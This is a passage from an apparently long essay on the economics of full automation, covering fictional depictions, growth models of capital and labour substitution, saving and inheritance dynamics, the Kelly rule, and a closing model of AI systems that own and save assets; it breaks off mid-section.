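The Culture fits Frase's communism. Brain's Australia is closer to socialism. Its recruiters say everything is free, but its residents need credits to share out limited resources. The America of *Manna* is harder to place. Its robots could supply everybody, as Jacob points out, yet the rich lock up the unemployed, and some residents suspect that their river water contains contraceptives. Brain's rich treat people much as Frase's exterminists do, but without the excuse of scarcity, so abundance may protect non-owners less than Frase's scheme suggests.

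Frase's categories describe people's lives better than they describe ownership. Rentism would feel much the same to a customer whether the patterns belonged to six families, a perpetual trust or a machine owner. The owner's identity would matter if customers wanted to change the system, because family members die, their estates are divided, and they may feel shame.

### How much a story can prove

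Fiction is good at showing how a mechanism works. The shared employment records in Brain's novella would weaken workers' bargaining position in a real labour market for the same reason they do in the story. Readers can check the legal gap in *Saturn's Children* by following the two rules, even if they believe nothing else in the plot.

Stories can describe daily life under a system that nobody has tried. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher makes this case in the foreword to Davies's *Economic Science Fictions* (2018), a collection of essays and stories, where he describes fictions as simulations that give us some sense of what living in a post-capitalist society would be like. An economic model could represent Brain's dormitory as a small, steady income in kind, but it would leave out the fifteen-minute meals and the robots that invent a rabid dog to make Jacob turn round.

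These stories don't establish how likely such futures are. In the introduction to *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson objects that science-fiction scenarios are meant to entertain and that few make sense to experts. Hanson instead starts from one technology, the uploading of human minds, and uses standard theories to work out what would follow. His method is more disciplined, but its conclusions still depend on the assumption that uploading becomes possible.

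Adding details to a story makes it more convincing but makes its events less probable. Brain's America depends on controlled ballots, total surveillance and obedient robot police. If these were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all three would be one in eight. They probably aren't independent, because a government with robot police could more easily control a ballot, but all three are still less likely together than any one of them is.

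Fiction is even less reliable about magnitudes. The founder in Brain's story makes a billion people self-sufficient for about $600 billion, or $600 each. The median American house costs nearly 700 times as much. Robots that build other robots might reduce the cost enormously, but Brain could have written $60,000 each and kept the plot almost unchanged. At that price the policy would fail, because hardly anyone who needed a share could pay for one.

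These stories also need characters readers can follow, the same need that kept the Macxes alive. SelfAwarePatterns points out that Stross gives his robots recognisably human motives even though humans are extinct. His machine owners are snobbish aristocrats, who are much easier to write than a company that buys assets and has no feelings about anyone. Jacob needs a way out, so strangers bring him a ticket. A forum post, *Manna by Marshall Brain*, complains that neither Jacob nor Burt then tries to help the people they lived with, although Burt had said the rich would ignore them both just as comfortable Americans once ignored the world's poor.

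The need for conflict, by contrast, favors stories in which shared ownership fails or never starts. A public fund that paid everyone a dividend for two centuries would make a dull novel, and Banks sets much of the action at the Culture's edges, among spies, mercenaries and wars. The large number of such stories is therefore poor evidence about how often either outcome would occur.

Some of these authors were also arguing for something. In the non-fiction work *The Second Intelligent Species*, Brain predicts that robots will speed up a rise in inequality that had already lasted thirty years. *Manna* dramatises the same forecast, so it shouldn't count as additional evidence for it. Fisher wants fiction to make alternatives to capitalism thinkable, which is a reason to write hopeful stories even if they are unlikely to come true.

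## Growth models: what happens to income when machines replace labour

An economist who builds a growth model chooses a formula for how much output capital and labour produce together, and wages and profits follow from it. In models of full automation, the results depend almost entirely on how easily machines can replace workers.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines, firms use about 5% more machinery per worker when σ is 0.5, and about 20% more when σ is 2.

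A standard formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, gives output Y from an amount of capital K and an amount of labour L:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production. In a competitive market, firms pay for each unit of capital or labour what the last unit adds to output. A firm that paid more would lose money, and rivals would outbid one that paid less. Calculus gives the return r on a unit of capital and the wage w:

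r = aK^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ)

w = (1 − a)L^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ)

Capital's total income is rK and labour's is wL. Dividing one by the other cancels Y and leaves:

rK / wL = [a / (1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

The ratio of capital income to labour income is therefore proportional to capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if σ is above 1 and lowers it if σ is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, the shares stay constant.

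Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so that the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold while technology does not change. The ratio is multiplied by 100 raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 0.5, the power is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.005 and capital's share of income to about 0.5%. If σ is 2, the power is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and capital's share to five sixths.

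| σ | Capital share afterwards | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high | 0.02% of its old level |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 4.6% of its old level |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high | 40% of its old level |

Wages rise in every row. When σ is 2, workers' share of income drops from 67% to 17%, but their wages quadruple because output is sixteen times larger.

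Trammell and Patel explain the low-σ case by comparing capital to water in a desert. An oasis owner who digs a new well earns more, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and their combined income shrinks. Trammell and Patel think this is why saving by the rich did not make inequality spiral in the past, contrary to the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013).

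Capital per worker has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, yet capital's share has not collapsed. The usual explanation is that new technology let each worker use more machinery, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers.

### When capital can work alone

When machines need workers to operate them, adding machines lowers what each machine earns and raises wages, because workers become scarcer relative to machines. For example, a carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Robots that can work without people break this link, so adding more of them need not raise wages.

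If a robot makes 10 chairs a day and a person makes 5, and neither needs the other, daily output is 10 times the number of robots plus 5 times the number of people. The billionth robot adds as many chairs as the first, so the return on a robot never falls. A worker adds 5 chairs however many robots there are, so adding robots no longer raises the wage. In the formula, this is the limit as σ goes to infinity.

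When σ is between 1 and infinity, capital can produce some output without labour but produces more with it. The return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but only to a floor, which is a third of the starting return in the σ = 2 example. Wages keep rising while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers' absolute incomes therefore depend on whether machines are perfect substitutes for them or only very close ones.

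### Machines that count as labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, treat a robot as a kind of worker. In their model, output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and tools, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Doubling all the inputs doubles output. Machines can replace people perfectly, but both still need ordinary capital.

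An extra machine worker adds to output exactly what its owner earns from it. It also lowers the wage by making labour more plentiful. Since wages and returns to capital add up to total output, the owners of ordinary capital gain whatever the existing workers lose.

In the long run investors also build more ordinary capital, because its return has gone up. If this capital keeps pace with machine labour, the wage returns to its old level. The table gives an example with 100 human workers and a σ of 1 between ordinary capital and total labour.

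| Stage | Ordinary capital | Machine workers | Output | Total human wages | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 67% |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 100 | 159 | 52.9 | 33% |
| Capital catches up | 200 | 100 | 200 | 66.7 | 33% |
| Much later | 10,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 66.7 | 0.7% |

Workers at the last stage earn what they did at the start, although the economy is a hundred times larger. Korinek and Stiglitz consider this outcome not too bad for workers who care only about absolute income. The transition may hurt workers, because capital can take decades to catch up after a major change in technology.

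The result is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Machine workers then compete with people for it, real wages fall, and landowners collect the gains. Scarce land can hurt workers even if factories do not need it, since rich owners can outbid workers for homes near the centre of a city.

Wages might fall slowly at first. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5% of world income. If that share stayed at 5%, a 100-fold increase in capital and labour would cut wages by about a fifth, and a millionfold increase would halve them. Trammell and Patel expect the share to eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, and wages would then fall much faster.

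### A ceiling on wages

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, bases his model on computing power instead of robots. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computation, controlling machinery where the work is physical, and that total computing power will grow without limit.

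Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. He shows that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them, and that some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

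Comparative advantage can protect human jobs in the long run only in work that the economy does not need more of as it grows. In trade theory, a country that is worse at making everything still gains by specialising in what it is least bad at, and people might expect the same to hold for human workers. But if only people did some bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would become so costly that someone would automate the task.

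If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (computing power + computing power that would replace all human workers)

A is the output from one unit of computation. A worker earns A times the number of units needed to replace them in their hardest task. For example, if replacing a driver takes 10 units of computation and each unit could produce $2 an hour elsewhere, the driver earns $20 an hour. People doing supplementary work earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs.

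This ceiling does not rise as computing power grows, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 calculations per second and its long-run potential at 10^54. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that potential.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without this technology. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so a competitive market must pay them at least as much in total as they would make there. This argument is correct within the model, but it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A real zone without AI would need farmland, buildings and energy, and workers who owned none of these would have to rent them in competition with machine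 owners. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, but that does not help someone who has only a wage.

The guarantee also covers only the total. If computing power limits automation, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If algorithms are the limit, a new program can take over a task overnight. Automating the last task that a group of workers can do always cuts their pay, because they lose the premium for a scarce skill. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) similarly finds that wages can rise as long as capital accumulates quickly enough relative to automation, but that they collapse if machines can do everything humans can.

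The ceiling can rise if technology keeps improving. Restrepo extends the model to let computers do research, which makes every unit of computation or labour more productive. His formula then implies that wages also grow for ever, but more slowly than output. For instance, if computing power grew 20% a year and research raised productivity 10% a year, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by about 30%.

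Trammell and Patel reach the same conclusion about income shares in a December 2025 essay, without a formal model. They expect capital's share to rise towards 100% under full automation with abundant capital, whatever happens to wages. They doubt that governments could prevent this by steering inventors towards technology that needs workers, because if growth continued and labour kept a fixed share of income, wages would keep rising until it became profitable to replace workers with machines.

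### Evidence from the past

Most estimates of σ are below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and put the long-run US figure between 0.45 and 0.87. Even at 0.87, the 100-fold increase in capital per worker would cut capital's share of income from a third to about 20%.

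*Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collects 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, but it falls to 0.3 after correction for problems in the studies' methods and for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others. A later version, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, attributes at least half of the drop to publication bias. The two reviews give different values of σ, but both reject 1.

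Trammell and Patel also argue that the direction of innovation suggests labour has been the bottleneck. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots. In practice, most innovation has saved labour rather than capital.

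These findings are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but much weaker evidence about machines that replace people completely, because the studies measure how firms using the equipment of their time responded to prices. That equipment, such as looms, lorries and computers, needed people to run, repair or build it. In Korinek and Stiglitz's formula, even if σ between ordinary capital and total labour stayed at 0.5 forever, the human share would still go to zero as machines made up more and more of that labour.

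So far nobody has automated a whole supply chain. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell points out that capital receives only about 50% of the income from American computers and electronics once the calculation includes the labour that went into the parts and the machines that made them. That share has been very stable. A sustained rise towards 100% for some large class of goods would be a clear sign that the old estimates no longer applied.

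### Will capital's share stop short of 100%?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income substantially but doubts that capital would take all of it. He points out that people invest only if the return covers their reward for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, plus the value their machines lose. Fast progress makes machines lose value quickly because they become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, investors need a return of about 33%, however much capital has already accumulated. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

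In the 100-fold example with σ at 2, the return on capital falls to 40% of its old level. Capital that once earned 12% a year would earn 4.8%, less than the 5% a year needed to replace worn-out machines. Nobody would build that much capital unless technology improved, which is a good reason not to read the example as a forecast.

The argument from obsolescence is less convincing in the long run. Machines become obsolete because better or cheaper ones arrive, but Albrecht's model leaves out the benefit of those new machines by assuming that a unit of saving always buys the same amount of capital. If the price of a $100,000 robot falls 30% a year, an investor who needs a 33% annual return has to earn $33,000 from it in the first year. Five years later, an identical robot costs about $16,800 and has to earn only about $5,500. If prices stop falling, obsolescence ends and the required return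 drops. Scarce land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, would be a more lasting obstacle.

Cheaper robots would lower wages, however. Employers would not pay a person $30,000 for work that a robot does for $5,500. Korinek and Stiglitz's constant wage depends on ordinary capital growing in step with machine labour. If machine workers keep getting cheaper relative to other equipment, investors will buy more of them and the wage will gradually fall.

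The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* (2026) that asking how easily capital substitutes for labour makes little sense once capital has replaced labour entirely. Albrecht agrees that perfect substitutes would drive labour's share to zero, so they mainly disagree about whether people will keep an advantage at anything. Albrecht goes too far in saying that labour would then be worthless. In the chair example, the worker's 5 chairs a day are a negligible part of output, but they are still worth as much as any other 5 chairs.

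### Work that people want people to do

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, expects people to invent new jobs, as they have before. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. Machines replaced farm workers, food became cheap, and the workers' descendants found better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

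Those new jobs paid well because machines could not yet do them. Under full automation, machines could do any new job as soon as it appeared, so the history of farming is reassuring only about jobs where customers insist on a human. Thompson thinks there will be many of these, because people value art, conversation and courtship for the human involved.

Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, has tested part of this idea. In the interview with Patel, he describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When the print was one of 500, the price of the human version fell a lot, but the price of the AI version did not change. Buyers seem to pay for a connection with a particular artist, so the extra value may shrink when the artist sells to a large audience.

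Imas expects the preference to matter beyond the arts. Even if software did nearly all of a doctor's work, patients might still pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person. But Imas stresses that economists have hardly any data on how much more people would pay, or for which tasks.

The effect on labour's share depends on how people divide their spending. If they always spent a fifth of their income on human services, and all other production used only machines, labour's share would stay near a fifth and wages would grow with the economy. Labour's share could even rise if, as machines made goods abundant, people tired of the goods so quickly that their total value fell, as the oasis owners' income did. Similarly, the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on them has fallen.

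Trammell expects the opposite for the economy as a whole, because machines also make new kinds of goods. As people grew richer, they found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted instead that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Patel adds that only humans care whether a human makes the coffee, so factories that buy robots from other factories to build more factories create no demand for baristas. If 60% of income went into building machines and people spent half of the remainder on human services, labour's share would be 20%. If 98% went into machines, it would be 1%, though wages could still be high in absolute terms.

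### When full automation might arrive

Trammell and Patel make no forecast of their own, but in January 2026 they added the results of a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The combined answers gave a 25% chance that machines would be able to automate all human work by 2058, and a 50% chance by a date just after 2100. AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that many of the researchers would probably give earlier dates now. The survey also asked about a stricter condition than the models require, since wages could lose their link to growth as soon as every job had a good machine-made alternative.

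Economists also disagree widely. Imas cites a 2026 post by Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh, who compared economists' labour-market forecasts and found disagreement in every direction. Imas trusts prediction markets, which combine many people's judgements, more than any single forecast. Albrecht asks readers to assume that labour's share will not reach zero for at least two decades, and otherwise declines to predict.

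Machines might be able to do all work years before there are enough of them to do it. Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of the delay. Matching eight billion human brains would require between 80,000 and 8 million times his estimate of the world's current computing power. Reaching that level would take 16 to 23 years if capacity doubled every year, or 44 to 62 years if it doubled about every 2.7 years, as it did from 1980 to 2007. Software that needed less computation than a brain would shorten the delay, and a shortage of energy or robot bodies would lengthen it.

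## Saving and inheritance: who stays in the owning class

Even if all income went to the owners of machines, some families could still join the owning class and others could drop out of it. Whether they do depends mostly on how much of their income they save and what they leave to their children.

### The most patient family

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) ends by considering families that live for ever and differ in how patient they are. Ramsey measured impatience with a discount rate. A family with a discount rate of 5% will give up 100 units of enjoyment now only for at least 105 next year. It gains by saving if its capital earns more than 5%, and prefers to spend the capital and then borrow if it earns less.

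Ramsey assumed that above a certain income, which he called bliss, more money brings no further satisfaction. Patient families save until they reach it, while the others grow poorer until they have just enough to stay alive. He described the result as two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the conjecture without the ceiling. Suppose family A has a discount rate of 3%, family B has a discount rate of 5%, and both earn wages. If capital returns 4%, A saves and B sells assets. As A adds machines to a fixed number of workers, each machine earns less, and A stops when the return falls to 3%. B still wants at least 5%, so it keeps selling until it has no assets left. It then lives on its wages, and A owns all the capital.

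Mitra and Sorger prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that an economy of this kind ends up in the same place whatever each household's starting wealth, and that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time.

The result assumes that each family's patience never changes, although children often differ from their parents. The standard model also forbids households to borrow against future wages, according to *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*. This rule protects impatient families, who lose their assets but keep their wages. Ramsey let them borrow until interest payments took all their income above subsistence.

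The model also has no newcomers. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025), new people keep arriving with no wealth, and families other than the most patient can sometimes keep some capital. This is probably because a growing population needs more machines, which keeps the return on capital above the most patient family's discount rate, and perhaps above other families' rates too.

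Finally, the return on capital in Becker's model falls as capital accumulates, but it may never fall if robots can work without people. Takashi Hayashi points out that at a constant interest rate, households split into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. Under a common assumption about how people value extra spending, the wealth of a family without wages grows at the rate of return minus the family's discount rate. At a 10% return, the wealth of families with discount rates of 3%, 5% and 12% would change by 7%, 5% and −2% a year.

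After a century, the 5% family would be 148 times richer than at the start, but would own less than a seventh as much as a 3% family that started with the same wealth. Only the 12% family's wealth would be shrinking toward zero, so Becker's result is weaker if the return never falls.

### How wages and equal division narrow the gap

Stiglitz (1969), in *Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, studied families that all save at the same rate and divide their estates equally. Suppose everyone earns a wage of 50 and saves 20% of all income, capital returns 5%, and population growth spreads each family's wealth over 2% more people every year.

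A person with 100 of capital has an income of 55 and saves 11. Dividing wealth among a growing family takes away 2, so wealth per person rises by 9, or 9% a year. A person with 2,000 has an income of 150 and saves 30, but division takes away 40, so wealth per person falls by 0.5%. Both move towards 1,000, where saving adds 20 and division takes away 20.

The poorer person catches up because of the wage, which provides 10 of the 11 units saved. For the richer person, equal division among heirs offsets the 30 units saved. If a single heir received the whole 2,000, the main line of the family would grow richer by 1.5% a year.

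Without the wage, both people's wealth per head would change at exactly the same rate, −1% a year, and one would stay twenty times as rich as the other for ever. The general rule for families without wages is:

growth of wealth per heir = saving rate × return − rate at which estates are divided

### Small differences in saving

At a 10% return, a family that saves 90% of its income increases its wealth by 9% a year, and one that saves 60% increases its wealth by 6%. If they start with equal wealth and reinvest continuously, the first is 20 times as rich as the second after a century. There are no wages or falling returns to narrow the gap.

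Dividing an estate between two heirs every 30 years lowers the annual growth of wealth per heir by 2.3 percentage points, to 6.7% in the thrifty family and 3.7% in the other. Each of the thrifty family's heirs is still 20 times as rich as each of the other's. If only the thrifty family divided its estates, each of its heirs would be about twice as rich as the other family's single heir. At this return, a family that divides its estates in two must save 23% of its income to keep wealth per heir constant.

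Marriage can cancel this dilution. If two children each inherit half an estate and marry people with equal inheritances, each couple is as rich as the parents were. Inherited wealth per person shrinks only if families have more than two children or heirs marry people with less.

Trammell and Patel say inequality would stabilise after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, they suggest an income Gini of around 0.95. They expect the last two conditions to fail, because the rich tend to save at higher rates and earn higher returns. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them. If one family earned 11% and another 10%, and both saved 90%, the first would be about two and a half times as rich after a century.

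Today, founders and early employees of fast-growing companies sometimes become richer than people with old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems start the companies, because the profits would go to the people who already own those systems.

Families also have to cover their living costs. Suppose a family needs 50 a year and earns 10% on its assets. With 500, it can live on the return. With 450, it must sell some assets every year, which lowers the next year's income, and it has nothing left after 23 years. A family that starts with 550 has 1,000 by then. Piketty uses this kind of pressure on the poor to explain why the rich save more. Trammell and Patel doubt that it is the main reason, since people with very high incomes also save more than people with fairly high ones.

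Some rich people may always want more capital. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel points to Mark Zuckerberg, who could take dividends from his Meta shares and spend them but prefers the company to build more data centres. Trammell expects people like this to save the most and eventually own most wealth. Imas replies that if people had enough of what capital produces, the return on capital would fall and the rich would spend more. The wealth gap would then widen more slowly, but his argument assumes that investors run out of profitable uses for machines.

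### Young people who start with nothing

Most people without rich parents build up wealth by saving part of their wages, and automation can make this harder long before it makes all work unnecessary. In the model in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012), people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work, spend half their wage and invest the rest in machines or in their own training. When they are old, they spend everything they earn from their machines and skills and leave no inheritance.

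Machines can replace unskilled workers perfectly but cannot replace skill. Sachs and Kotlikoff then make machines ten times as productive without warning.

| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |

The improvement in machines has the same effect as suddenly adding about ten unskilled workers for every young person, so the wage halves. The people who are old at that moment own the machines and the skills, and their lifetime wellbeing almost doubles on Sachs and Kotlikoff's measure. The young have half as much to save, so the next generation has fewer machines and less skill, and earns even less. The return on saving eventually quadruples, but later generations are still about 20% worse off than if the machines had never improved.

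The young lose because their wages are their only way to acquire assets. If the old left part of their windfall to their children, this loss would shrink and might disappear. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose a similar transfer through the government, which would take about a fifth of the machines from the old, keep ownership of them, and pay most of the income from them to each new generation. In their example, everyone gains from this policy.

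*Robots*, a follow-up by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), is less gloomy. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots harm later generations but large ones help them in the long run. Harm is more likely when people save little.

Even this limited saving might stop under full automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), workers save a fixed fraction of their wages, so they stop saving if labour income falls to zero. Depending on how automation proceeds, labour income can instead stay above a positive floor, and workers can then keep saving.

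### Passing on a fortune

Trammell and Patel argue that in an economy without wages, a child's economic position would depend equally on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction they pass on. Parents with 40 million who leave half of it to four children give each of them 5 million, while parents with 10 million who leave it all to an only child give twice as much. The knowledge and genes that parents pass on would matter much less, since they would no longer raise anyone's earnings. Upbringing could still matter because children may learn from their parents how much to save.

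Today, if an heir wastes a fortune, later generations can still earn wages and save. Trammell and Patel think that without wages, extravagant heirs would be the only remaining limit on family fortunes, and a family that lost its fortune could almost never recover.

The table compares four ways of passing on a fortune of 1 million. In each case the return is 10%, the family or trustees save 90% of it, every descendant has two children, and spouses bring no money. After 90 years and three transfers, the fortune has grown to about 3.3 billion and there are eight great-grandchildren.

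| Arrangement | What the great-grandchildren have |
|---|---|
| Single heir | One owns 3.3 billion and seven own nothing |
| Equal division | Each owns 412 million |
| Perpetual trust | None owns the capital, and each receives 4.1 million a year |
| Equal gifts during life | Each owns 412 million, and receives it decades earlier |

Leaving everything to a single heir keeps the fortune whole, so the main line grows richer than families that divide theirs. But the other seven great-grandchildren cannot earn a living and need the owner's support. One extravagant heir can also lose the whole fortune. If each holder has a one-in-ten chance of spending everything, the fortune has a 73% chance of surviving three holders. Each branch of an equally divided fortune has the same chance, but an extravagant cousin in one branch doesn't ruin the others.

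Menchik (1980), in *Primogeniture, Equal Sharing, and the U.S. Distribution of Wealth*, found that the American parents he studied usually divided their estates equally among their children. He agrees that leaving everything to the eldest produces more inequality. Parents might change their habits if the way they divided their estates mattered more, but if children depended entirely on inheritance, parents would also have a strong reason to leave something to each of them.

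Perpetual trusts guard against extravagance by preventing heirs from spending the capital. The heirs in the table still have as much to spend each year as under equal division. Trammell and Patel expect families to use such arrangements more, because complex trusts have become easier to set up and an AI system may be easier than a person to bind to a fixed policy. One to two centuries ago, nearly all Western countries abolished the fee tail, a stricter device that kept land in the family line.

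Foundations gain for a similar reason, although they don't have to support anyone's descendants. American law makes them spend 5% of their assets each year, which would be half their income at a 10% return but only a tenth of it at a 50% return.

Gifts during life let children support themselves while their parents are alive, but also let them waste the money sooner. Some families may leave less than they now do. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of the money people leave is unspent only because they died earlier than planned.

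Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs and buy an annuity, an income that stops when they die. Their children start with nothing and save from wages, as their parents did. In an economy without wages, the children would have nothing to save from, and the capital would stay with whoever had sold the annuities.

### Risk and the Kelly rule

An owner who saves almost everything can still lose it on bad investments. Trammell and Patel expect talent for picking investments to stop mattering eventually, because everyone with the same budget could buy equally good advice from AI systems. People would still differ in how much risk they took.

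Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a player can bet any part of their wealth on heads at even odds. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets, the player stakes a share of their wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20%. Over 100 rounds a typical player wins 60 and loses 40, so 100 units grow to 100 × 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 749.

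| Share of wealth staked each round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 749 | 5,050 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.4 million |
| 100% | 0 | 8.3 billion |

The averages rise with the stake because a tiny number of lucky players win enormous amounts. Someone who stakes everything each round has money at the end only if they win all 100 rounds, which happens about once in 15 sextillion attempts. Almost everyone who bets too much is ruined, and players who bet too little fall steadily behind. After 1,000 rounds, the typical player who stakes 20% has about 160 times as much as the typical player who stakes 10%.

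Trammell and Patel generalise this result. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and some people roughly follow the Kelly rule, those people will almost certainly own more than 99% of wealth, or any other fraction below 100%, if the economy lasts long enough.

The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which doesn't suit everyone. A person who fears poverty more than they value a larger share could sensibly take less risk. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large share but start far behind the richest to take unusually large risks, while warning that they will probably go bust. The family with 450 in assets and living costs of 50 faces a similar choice. It needs a return above 11% just to keep its wealth from shrinking, so investing cautiously would only delay its ruin.

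### Giving, shocks, taxes and longer lives

Trammell and Patel's prediction assumes that the rich do not become far more generous. Mowshowitz thinks that people without capital would eventually depend on charity, from governments or private donors, and that supporting them would cost little compared with total wealth. Suppose a family's fortune would grow 9% a year if it gave nothing, but it gives away 2% a year, so the fortune grows 7%. After a century, the family would own about a seventh as much as an equally thrifty family that gave nothing, but its yearly gifts would be over a thousand times larger than at the start. Generous owners would control a shrinking share of wealth but could still support everyone for as long as they kept giving.

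Wars and other disasters have sometimes broken up fortunes. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might make the world stable enough to prevent such shocks. Even if shocks continued, they would do less to equalise wealth if people no longer earned wages. A war that destroyed half of every family's machines would leave each family's share of wealth unchanged, and a family ruined at random would have no wages with which to rebuild. To reduce inequality, a shock would have to hit the largest fortunes hardest or transfer property to people who had none.

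In the example of the two families, governments could deliberately stop the gap from widening with a tax that took three more percentage points a year from the thrifty family. Trammell and Patel write that if governments permanently limited inequality, the families with the most children could come to own the largest share of wealth. Without such a limit, having more children mainly divides a fortune into smaller parts.

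Longer lives would change inheritance most directly. Mowshowitz expects medicine to stop the very rich from ageing, leaving no estates to pass on or tax. In Patel's interview, Trammell says that people who live forever could keep most wealth even if they had few children.

Longer lives could have an extreme effect on owners' children well before anyone became immortal. If a woman has a daughter at 30 and dies at 90, the daughter inherits at 60. With wealth growing 9% a year, the fortune will have grown to about 220 times its size at the daughter's birth. If the mother lives to 150, the daughter inherits at 120, and the fortune will have grown to about 49,000 times its size. Trammell and Patel expect parents either to give away far more while they are alive or to leave each generation poor for most of its life. If owners stopped dying, their children would own only what they received as gifts.

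## Models in which machines save and own

In Becker's proof the most patient family ends up with all the capital, and the argument doesn't require that family to be human. An AI system that could own assets would have to pay for electricity and spare parts, but it would have no children to feed and might not want to buy anything else, so it might save more than even the thriftiest people.

### A saver that spends nothing

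Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and machines own 1%. Every asset earns 10% a year, and all owners continuously reinvest what they don't spend. Humans spend 3% of their wealth a year and machines spend nothing, so human wealth grows at 7% a year and machine wealth at 10%.

The ratio between the two holdings changes by 3% a year, so the 99-fold gap between them takes ln 99 ÷ 0.03, or about 153 years, to close. By then humans own and spend about 45,000 times as much as at the start. If factories can make more of everything people want, the only loss to humans is that their share of total wealth has shrunk.

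### When land and energy run short

JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a lecture by the economist Anton Korinek, counts computing power and robots as productive assets that can be reproduced, and land, energy and raw materials as ones that cannot.

Suppose all owners, human or machine, keep the same fraction of their wealth in land and energy sources. The price of these assets then rises at the same rate as total wealth, which is just over 7% a year at first, when humans hold nearly everything, and almost 10% once machines do. Human wealth still grows at 7%, so by then the amount of land it could buy falls by about 3% a year and halves about every 23 years.

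In the table, food and housing make up a fifth of human spending at the start, their prices follow the price of land, and the human population stays constant.

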